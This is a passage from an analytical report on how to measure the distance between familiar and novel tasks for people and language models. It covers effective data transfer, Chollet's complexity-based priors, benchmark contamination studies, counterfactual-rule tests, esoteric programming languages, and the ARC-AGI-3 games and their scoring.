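They propose α as a measure of how close two kinds of data are, with a smaller α meaning closer. The measure is directed, so the distance from English to Python can differ from the distance from Python to English, though they measured only transfer to Python. The amount of data that the earlier training replaces also depends on k. Adding other code to the pretraining raised k elevenfold, which is why the third row is higher than the first. It also lowered α, which reduced the increase to about fourfold.

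The researchers worried that the text already contained some Python, in which case part of the apparent transfer would be ordinary training on Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers added that much real Python to the text. If hidden Python had explained the whole effect, the effective amount should have doubled, but it grew by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was transfer from the text.

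Effective data can also reveal negative transfer. Among networks with about 1 million parameters that were trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, those trained from scratch predicted Python better than those that had been pretrained. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pretraining had left the weights too fixed to adapt to the new data. However, they had not adjusted the training procedure much for fine-tuning, and a better procedure might have avoided the problem.

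Attempting a task without practice corresponds to fine-tuning on no data. The law does not work at zero, so the researchers used a single character instead. For a network the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they estimated that training on text helped as much as training on 370 million characters of Python. This estimate comes closest to measuring distance for first-contact performance, but they call it speculative. It applies the law to a network about a hundred times larger than those they had tested, and to far less data.

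Later work tries to separate the relevance of pretraining from its amount, which flight trainers mixed up. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a law that includes the number of pretraining steps, then extrapolates to unlimited steps. The remainder is the "transfer gap", which the paper loosely defines as the greatest benefit pretraining could give in theory. A large dataset that is only distantly related to a task could then have a lower maximum benefit than a small but closely related one, even if it helps more at the start.

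Calculating effective data for a commercial model would mean training another network of the same size from scratch on the new task. Only the company that built the model could do that, and a game with a handful of levels would not provide enough training data. The calculation is impossible for people. The formula requires learners that differ only in experience, but the program also learned differently from people. The ratio of the program's 4 million inputs to the 3,000 that people needed, about 1,300, therefore does not measure only the effect of human experience.

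### The length of what is missing

Chollet considers a program that solves the task and defines distance by how much of that program a learner would still have to add. This definition doesn't refer to time or data. It uses algorithmic complexity, H(s), which is the length of the shortest program that produces s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input, without counting the length of t.

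The distance from game A to game B is then the part of B's solution that A's solution does not supply:

difficulty from A to B = H(solution of B | solution of A) ÷ H(solution of B)

Suppose the shortest program that solves game A has 400 lines, the shortest for game B has 1,000, and they share 300. (Lines stand in for the bits that the theory uses.) A player who has mastered A still lacks 700 of the 1,000 lines for B, so the difficulty is 0.7. A player who has mastered B lacks 100 of the 400 lines for A, so the difficulty is 0.25. The distance is longer from the simple game to the complicated one than in the other direction.

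Chollet uses the same idea for a single task. His generalization difficulty is the share of the final solution that is missing from the shortest program that gets every practice example right. (He describes it as the share that practice explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.) In one of his examples, the practice data are two labelled points on a line, with −0.75 false and 0.15 true. A very short program that calls only points above zero true fits both, but it discards their exact positions and fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

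For the learner, he defines priors as the share of the solution that is already there at the start:

priors = (H(solution) − H(solution | learner at the start)) ÷ H(solution)

If a game takes 1,000 lines to solve and a person's knowledge supplies 800 of them, the person's priors are 0.8. A model whose training supplies 400 lines has priors of 0.4, so the same game is much newer to it. Knowledge of other subjects makes almost no difference to either figure. Experience is the useful new information that the learner picks up at each step of practice, again as a share of the solution. Roughly, his measure of intelligence is

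skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over many tasks. If two players reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks with the same experience, the one who started with less of the solution gets more credit.

This definition of priors counts what a learner has, whether or not the learner would think of using it. Chollet specifies that the learner need not be able to produce the solution. The students who had memorized the story of the general and the fortress therefore had nearly all of the solution to the doctor's puzzle. By this measure, the puzzle was equally close for students with and without the hint, yet only 20% of those without it solved the puzzle.

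Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, raises the more basic objection that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually accept this because switching languages changes every length by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs. But Chollet divides one length by another, so the fixed amount can determine the result. Suppose the missing part is 1 bit and the whole solution is 100 bits, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every program, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty rises to almost 1, so the same two tasks go from nearly identical to almost completely different.

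Researchers could agree on one simple language, but Gurevich points out that no program can calculate H in general, or even come within a fixed margin of it. He thinks the formulas are better understood as motivation for the approach than as its foundation. Chollet makes a similar concession by suggesting a computable approximation.

### One program for two games

The ARC Prize Foundation used programs to check whether its games were different enough from one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If such a program existed, the games were probably too alike.

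In the invented example, the separate solutions to games A and B have 400 and 1,000 lines, or 1,400 in total. A single program for both games needs their 300 shared lines only once, so it has 1,100 lines. Because that is only 21% shorter, the games count as different, even though a player who has mastered B already has three quarters of what A requires.

If the separate programs are as short as possible, very few pairs of games can meet the threshold. Suppose the shortest program for game A has 400 lines and the shortest for game B has 1,000. A program that solves both games also solves B, so it must have at least 1,000 lines. Even if the program for B contained the entire program for A, the saving would be 400 lines out of 1,400, or 29%. A saving of 50% is possible only if the two shortest programs are equally long and one program of that length solves both games.

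Programs written in practice are rarely as short as possible. If two developers each wrote 600 lines for a game that needs only 300, one tidy program of 500 lines could replace both and save 58%. The test would then flag the games partly because the original programs were wordy. The result depends on who writes the programs and how much effort they put into shortening them.

The test also applies only to pairs of games. The foundation separately requires its games to be new relative to existing video games, but nobody can write out everything a player knows as a program and compare that with a new game. Every pair in a collection could pass even if many of the games were close to something people played as children.

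### Distances between datasets and rated scales

If both tasks come with many examples, researchers can compare the examples directly. Task2Vec runs each dataset through the same neural network and measures how much each of the network's weights matters for the task. This gives a list of numbers for each dataset, and similar lists mean the tasks are close. Optimal transport finds the way to move the points in one dataset onto those in the other with the least total movement, then takes the average distance moved as the distance between the datasets.

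Researchers use distances between datasets to choose one for pretraining before they spend money on it. This method is poorly suited to an unfamiliar game, because there are no examples of it to compare at the start. The result also depends on how someone defines the distance between two examples. Goodman raised the same problem about similarity, which depends on the properties being compared. If the measure compares colours, a game is far from its recoloured copy, but if it compares only the positions of objects, the distance between them is zero.

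Other researchers ask a rater how unusual a task is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, include a scale of atypicality from 0 to 5 or more. It rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests:

- "What is 2 + 2?" gets 0, because the same question appears in many places.
- The sum of two very long numbers gets 3. Addition is common, but these two numbers are not.
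- A request for 20 Formula 1 circuits shaped like constellations gets 5.

They had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on this scale and 17 others, such as how much logical reasoning a question requires. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample of the questions. They also recorded how easy each answer was to guess. They then trained a simple statistical program to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right.

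The score for the predictions is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. With all 19 ratings, the average score was 0.84. With only atypicality, guessability and the time a competent person would need, it was 0.74, but it fell to 0.64 for questions from benchmarks that the program had not trained on.

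This is only weak evidence that familiarity accounts for much of what language models can do. Zhou and colleagues did not report a prediction from atypicality alone. When they left out all three ratings and kept the other 16, the average fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Unusual questions also tended to be demanding in other ways, so a model may fail on them because they require more reasoning.

The scale does not account for what a particular learner has seen before. The rater is told to score anything from a standard test or benchmark below 5, so the public ARC-AGI-3 games would lose their top rating even for a person who has never heard of them. A riddle that thousands of websites repeat gets a 0, which may be about right for a model trained on those websites but is wrong for a child hearing it for the first time.

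### What each measure can compare

The last table compares the measures. "Directed" means that the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A.

| Measure | Depends on the learner | Directed | Available before anyone plays | People | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent savings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a course; roughly, for a lifetime | Roughly, with disguised tasks |
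| Transfer effectiveness ratio | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a course | Rarely |
| Effective data transferred | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for the developer |
| Chollet's priors | Yes | Yes | In theory | No | No |
| Chollet's task-to-task difficulty | No | Yes | In theory | No | No |
| 50% program test | No | No | Yes | Same answer for everyone | Same answer for everyone |
| Dataset distances | Only if one dataset is the learner's own | Usually not | Yes, with examples | No | Only for the developer |
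| Atypicality scale | No | Does not compare pairs | Yes | Same answer for everyone | Same answer for everyone |

The easiest measures to apply to both people and closed models ignore the learner. A program test or an atypicality rating gives the same number for a child, a retired chess player and a language model, so it misses the differences in knowledge that this report is about. Percent savings is the only learner-dependent measure that outsiders can apply to both people and closed models. They can give a person and a model the same game with and without recognizable objects, then calculate how much time the recognizable objects saved each of them. This works only if both eventually finish the version without recognizable objects, because the formula needs their completion times.

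### Why there is no common unit

Researchers have no agreed way to convert between these measures. One gives a percentage of time and another gives characters of Python, and any conversion between them would differ for each learner. Hernandez and colleagues found that the same text helped a larger network more. If researchers doubled the size of a model and kept the training data the same, the distance measured in data would change, but a rating of atypicality would not.

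A common scale would also need a common zero point, which would be a learner with no relevant experience. An untrained network is close to this, although its design still includes assumptions, such as the one about repeated patterns that helped the program in the smaller platform game. We can't observe a person with no relevant experience. So we can measure how much longer people take when a game hides its objects, but not how long they would take if they had never seen an object.

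Transfer distance may not be a single quantity. Barnett and Ceci described it with nine dimensions and Chen and Klahr with three, and a task can be near on one dimension and far on another. For example, two games might have the same rules but look different, while two others look alike but have different rules. To measure distance with a single number, we have to decide which pair is closer, and the right decision depends on whether the player struggles more with seeing or with reasoning.

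Singley and Anderson came closest to joining two families of measures, because they used a count of shared rules to predict savings as a percentage, which they could check against the result. They could make the prediction because the typists had learned their first text editor in the laboratory, so the researchers knew almost exactly which rules each person had. No such list of rules exists for an adult playing an unfamiliar game or a language model trained on trillions of words.

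## What language models bring to an unfamiliar task

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned from trillions of words of training data, but researchers can search that data if the developers publish it. They can look for exact copies of a test question, paraphrases, and large numbers of questions of the same type. It is harder to find out whether the model learned a required method from the data, because the method may appear there with different numbers or in another subject.

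### Copies and paraphrases

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items or close equivalents. Developers usually check for it by searching for matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test question and the training data. For GPT-4, it looked for shared strings of 50 characters.

Text search finds exact copies of test questions only if someone runs it on the right data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared in that data word for word. The developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the mistake.

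Text search also misses paraphrases. One exercise in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. The Olmo 3 data contains another program that does this with different names and comments. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a semantic duplicate, meaning a differently worded training item from which a model can learn enough to solve the test question.

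The search for semantic duplicates used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It compared the test questions with all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data. A language model then judged the closest matches, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it had flagged.

Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the problems in a test taken from the programming contest site CodeForces had at least one semantic duplicate. The best single standard filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

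These figures depend on how the researchers define and judge duplicates. Their definition includes training items that pose a more general problem or only supply the key insight. The first judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as different. With up to 500 matches per problem, that error rate could produce a false duplicate for almost every problem, so the result depends on the second judge catching most of these mistakes. But the researchers searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so they probably missed many real duplicates in the rest.

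To measure how much duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies or paraphrases of half the questions in a test, with worked answers from a stronger model. They tested it on both halves, and on a related test to see whether any improvement carried over. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ranges covering several ways of paraphrasing. MuSR consists of questions about stories such as murder mysteries.

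| Test | Trained on | Before | Practised half | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| | Paraphrases | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
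| | Paraphrases | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had not practised as on those it had, so it must have learned something about this type of question. On MBPP, the model mostly learned particular answers from exact copies, while paraphrases also helped it with other exercises and with the related programming test. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped and sometimes hurt performance.

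Spiesberger and colleagues describe the MuSR pattern as shallow generalization, because the gains spread within the test but not to the related one. The evidence that the gains don't spread further is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the test related to MuSR, which may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. For ZebraLogic, the test treated as related consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

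They also tried a more realistic amount of contamination, estimated from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. About 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. When they mixed in paraphrases of MuSR questions at this rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpractised MuSR questions than they did after clean training. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment estimates how much scores on a reasoning test would be inflated if the training data covered it as thoroughly as basic programming.

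### Practice on the same type of task

A developer can make a test familiar to a model without having any of its questions. The ARC Prize Foundation kept secret the official puzzles of its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that training on millions of generated puzzles can cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a model, like Chollet's lookup table, has little need to adapt during the test.

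People cannot practise on this scale. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, so a million of them would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take about ten times as long, so a million of those would take about 40 years, or a whole career.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the foundation relied on evidence from the model's reasoning, where it used ARC's colour code unprompted. The model is unlikely to have done this by luck. Even if it had known which ten colours ARC uses and matched them to the digits at random, it would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both green and magenta right.

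But the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles or from programs that display them, without dense practice. A better test of the foundation's argument would compare the model's scores on two sets of secret puzzles that people find equally hard, one similar to the public puzzles and one not. If dense practice explains the high scores, the model should score much lower on the second set.

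### Shared procedures

Training data can also help a model by showing it a method. A page that explains how to calculate the slope of a line through two points can help with a question about any pair of points, even if the page contains none of the numbers in the question. Searching the training data for similar text would not establish that the model used the page. Retraining the model without the page would test this directly, but doing so for each of millions of pages would take too much compute.

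Influence functions estimate the result of that experiment without the retraining. In simplified form,

influence = g(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(answer) is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make its answer more probable, and g(document) is the direction in which training on the document pushes them. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. The score is positive if the document pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

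In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models, made by the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

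Ruis and colleagues found that documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, while each factual question depended on different documents. The 100 most influential documents included an explanation or a program for calculating slopes for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply methods learned from many documents rather than simply looking up answers.

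The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is good evidence only if the sample contained those answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents. For the slope questions and equations, they found answers to only three steps altogether, so the absence is much weaker evidence there. The researchers also admit that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant.

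Influence functions are also an uncertain method. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested them on small models by retraining the models. They removed all sentences with a certain property from the training data, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"), and checked that the model no longer learned the property. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property. A document about slopes might therefore score highly because of something else it shares with the question, such as its layout. Ruis and colleagues found that the format of the reasoning steps explained some of the overlap between questions, though they attribute most of it to the method used to solve them.

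A more direct approach is to choose the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining a network on the output of simple algorithms improved certain kinds of algorithmic reasoning, and that the benefit depended on the type of data.

Even if Ruis and colleagues are right, they found only near transfer. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with other kinds of mathematics, so the results suggest that models can reuse a method with new numbers, but not that they can apply it to a new kind of problem.

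### Changing a rule

Researchers can test how far a method carries over by changing one rule of a familiar task to create a counterfactual task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, the model had to add numbers in base 9. The method of adding and carrying stays the same, but base 9 has no digit 9, so 14 + 25 makes 40 instead of 39. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers encouraged it to think step by step.

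| Number base | Two digits | Two digits, after 16 worked examples | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 24.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-4 generally interpreted the other bases correctly, and in base 9 it could name the next number 90% of the time. With two-digit numbers and no examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that a base's frequency in the training data mattered more than its closeness to 10.

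The worked examples narrowed the gap between bases 10 and 9 from 60 points to 12, and closed the gap between bases 10 and 8. Wu and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap because the improvement was levelling off. But GPT-4 evidently learned a good deal about an unfamiliar version of the task from a single prompt.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that even the probability of the correct answer affects a language model's accuracy. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better when the letters had moved 13 places than when they had moved 12. Both shifts take the same steps to decode, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet.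 One message with a shift of 12 began "Well, it was not exactly planned", and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They found that most of the differences between common and rare versions of a task disappeared. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But its accuracy on coded messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones. The amount of reasoning can therefore show that a task is unfamiliar even when the model gets nearly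 everything right.

Smaller models trained with reinforcement learning still had trouble with changed rules a year later. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when questions contained rules that contradicted what the models had learned, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Rare programming languages

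Some of the clearest results for the strong models of 2026 come from programming languages that hardly anyone uses. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in Python and in five deliberately strange languages. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. The models received the documentation for each language. The table gives the best score for each language across all models and the five prompting methods, and the number of GitHub repositories labelled with the language's name.

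| Language | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models could not make up for their unfamiliarity with the languages.

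However, rarity alone does not explain the scores. The models did best in Befunge-98, although Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many repositories. The languages are also hard by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. The gap between the scores in Python and in the other languages therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

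The same problems became much easier when models could experiment freely. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), models worked as agents in four of the five languages, all but Unlambda. They could run and correct their programs without limit but had only three submissions per problem. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, GPT-5.4 had averaged about 5% in these four languages, even when it could see its program's errors and make up to five attempts.

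The stronger agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly, then corrected the Python until the generated code worked. When the experimenters forbade this, success rates fell by up to 63 percentage points. The method let the models apply what they knew to a language they hardly knew, which is transfer, but it worked only because they knew Python so well.

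Tools were not enough by themselves. Another model, Kimi K2.5, solved only 11.3% of the problems under the same conditions.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

Knowledge of familiar games can also hinder a model. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3 games, on which both models scored below 0.5%. Its staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

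GPT-5.5's theory that ls20 was Breakout was one of many such mistakes. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern, but GPT-5.5 likened it to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle about filling areas with colour. Typically, a model found a resemblance to a known game, based a theory of the whole game on it and wasted its moves testing that theory.

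Models also carried wrong ideas from one level to the next. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus inferred that it had to click each target to fill it, and never corrected this mistake. This negative transfer came from the game's own first level, which was easy enough to finish with the wrong idea.

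Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but failed to stick to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The replays show that false analogies occur, but not how much they lower scores. ARC Prize does not report how many runs failed because of a false analogy, and the most common problem was that models saw what an action did but did not work out how it could help them win. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate run designed to draw out its thinking, which may have encouraged it to name games. In the study by Liu and colleagues, models also made analogies in about a fifth of the runs they completed.

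Masking could settle whether the analogies themselves hurt performance. If GPT-5.5 did better in a version of ls20 that had the same rules but no longer looked like Breakout, the resemblance must have made it play worse.

### Broad transfer or broad coverage

On one view, language models learn general skills in training and apply them to many kinds of tasks. On the other, they do well only on tasks similar to those in their training, and they seem general because that training covered so much.

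The results for o1 are good evidence for the first view. Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of simple tasks, and OpenAI probably did not give o1 much practice at forming acronyms from second letters. Reinforcement on reasoning problems apparently improved performance on tasks that were not part of the training. But OpenAI has not published the training tasks, and o1 may differ from earlier models in other ways. The agents that learned to program in Shakespeare and Whitespace also support this view, as do the paraphrased MBPP exercises that raised scores on another programming test by 12 points.

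Models have also produced results that could not have been in their training data. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a system, described by Steve Hsu in late 2025, that found a new result in quantum physics. The later 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 also came from games that the foundation had kept secret.

Months before that score, the foundation argued in the same paper that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covers the necessary knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. On this account, a new result in physics is impressive but not surprising, because their training covers physics well. The account also fits the finding that the accuracy of GPT-4 and o1 depends on how probable the answer is, since someone who had fully mastered a cipher would decode likely and unlikely messages equally well.

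People's reasoning also depends on what they know, as the Brazilian street children and the bridge experts showed, though perhaps less than a model's does. The foundation's claim that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field is therefore too strong.

A score on one new test cannot show which of the two views is right. Sceptics can suspect that a model that does well was trained on something similar, and defenders can blame a poor score on the difficulty of the task. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control a model's training data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe one in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. In another, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up words, and the models learned how to use them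 from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Both experiments tested small models learning grammar, and even there the results were mixed.

A similar experiment could test the effects of reinforcement learning. Researchers would take two copies of a model with public training data and train one on mathematics problems. They would then search the public data for anything similar to a set of games and give both copies the games. If the trained copy did better, practice at mathematics must have helped with games. Testing both copies on a common and a rare version of the same task, such as addition in base 8 and base 9, would also show whether the trained copy had become less dependent on familiarity.

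Seeing 16 examples more than doubled GPT-4's score on base-9 addition, which suggests that it did not depend entirely on its training data. But if it had fully learned the general method of addition, it should hardly have needed the examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and the later results with rare languages suggest the same. A strong model can go well beyond what its training covered if it can connect the new task to something it has learned well.

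### A lifetime and a training run

Language models can draw on a much larger history of text than people can. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 22 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years, which is more than anyone actually reads, would read about 7 billion words. The model's training text is more than 3,000 times as long.

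Counting words leaves out most of what people learn from. People learn by acting on things from infancy. A child who drops a cup, for example, sees it fall and hears it break. Much of the knowledge people bring to a game is about what happens when they push, drop or hide something. A model learns about such things mostly from descriptions and pictures that people made. It acts and learns from the consequences mainly during reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

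Ten people who try an unfamiliar game also bring different experience to it, and one of them may know a similar puzzle, whereas ten runs of the same model all start with the same training. The runs can still differ because the model's output is partly random, but if the training data has made the model likely to interpret a certain picture as Breakout, every run has that tendency.

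## The ARC-AGI-3 games: one test of novelty in detail

ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 games so that remembering other games, such as Breakout, would not be enough to win. In March 2026 no language model scored above 0.5% on them, but by November several scored above 97%. Published records of human and AI play help show how much of that rise came from models handling novelty better.

### The rules of the test

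All 135 games are turn-based, so nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo and clicking on any cell. People see the grid as a picture in up to 16 colours, while models receive it as text. Both get the same short instruction, which tells them they are playing a game and their goal is to win.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games may rely only on core knowledge. A game may require players to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or have an inside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. It may not use letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues' original platform game would break this rule because it has a key and a door, while their version with plain blocks would come much closer to meeting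 it.

The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial. Someone pressing buttons at random would win the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. For later levels, the designers required that random play not win even in a million moves. These levels combine what earlier ones taught and can add something new. The second level of ar25, for instance, introduces a mirror axis that the player can move. Such a level is itself partly novel by Ying and colleagues' definition.

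The 25 public games are easier than the private ones, and some of their mechanics are different. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can prepare for games they have already played. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the player's moves with the human baseline:

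level score = (baseline moves ÷ player's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and an AI system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Without squaring, these scores would be 10% and 50%, so squaring penalizes extra moves more heavily. Only moves in the game count, so longer reasoning before a move does not lower the score.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with the level number as the weight. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. The final score is the average over all games. If every game had six levels, a model that matched the baseline on each game's first level, the tutorial, and completed no others would score 4.8%. GPT-5.5 scored far lower, at 0.43%.

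A player who beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level. The paper's text sets the maximum at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation confirms 115%. The maximum affects how far a good level can make up for a bad one. If a model gets the maximum on the first five of six levels, the documented rule lets it take up to 26% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula, it could take more than twice as many moves as the baseline.

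In April 2026, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Before then, a single slow level kept a player's total score below 100%. Now a player can reach 100% despite some slow levels by doing better than the baseline on others, although ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as beating every level at or above the baseline.

The other change in April was to the baseline, which had been the second-best human result on each level. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it, so a strict baseline partly rewarded luck. The baseline is now the middle result, or the slower of the two middle results when the number of players is even. Suppose ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 22, 25, 30, 31, 33, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 12 and the new one 30, so the score of an AI system that takes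 30 moves would rise from 16% to 100%.

ARC Prize put the overall effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That was a large change for AI systems that had scored below 1%. The new scoring may partly explain why the March launch announcement gave 0.26% for leading AI systems, while the April paper lists scores from 0.10% to 0.50%.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times the baseline number of moves on a level. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, so the model also loses any chance to score on later levels. A model that needed six times the baseline to finish the first of six levels, then matched the baseline on the other five, would score 95% without the limit and zero with it. The paper calls the limit's effect negligible because finishing a level at that point would earn only 4% for that level. That is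 right only if models that are very slow on one level would also do badly on the rest, which may have been true of early models.

### How people did

The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's post about the same study, published six days earlier, gives 458 participants. Neither explains the difference. The post may have used an earlier count or left out people whose sessions ARC Prize excluded because they rushed through games with little effort.

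About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Games that failed went back to their designers for more work. In the end ARC Prize kept 135 games, about a third of the candidates.

The launch announcement from ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people as a group could finish every game, not that a typical person could. In the published table of the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a full solution. Leaving out one game, lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solutions, raises the share only to 45%.

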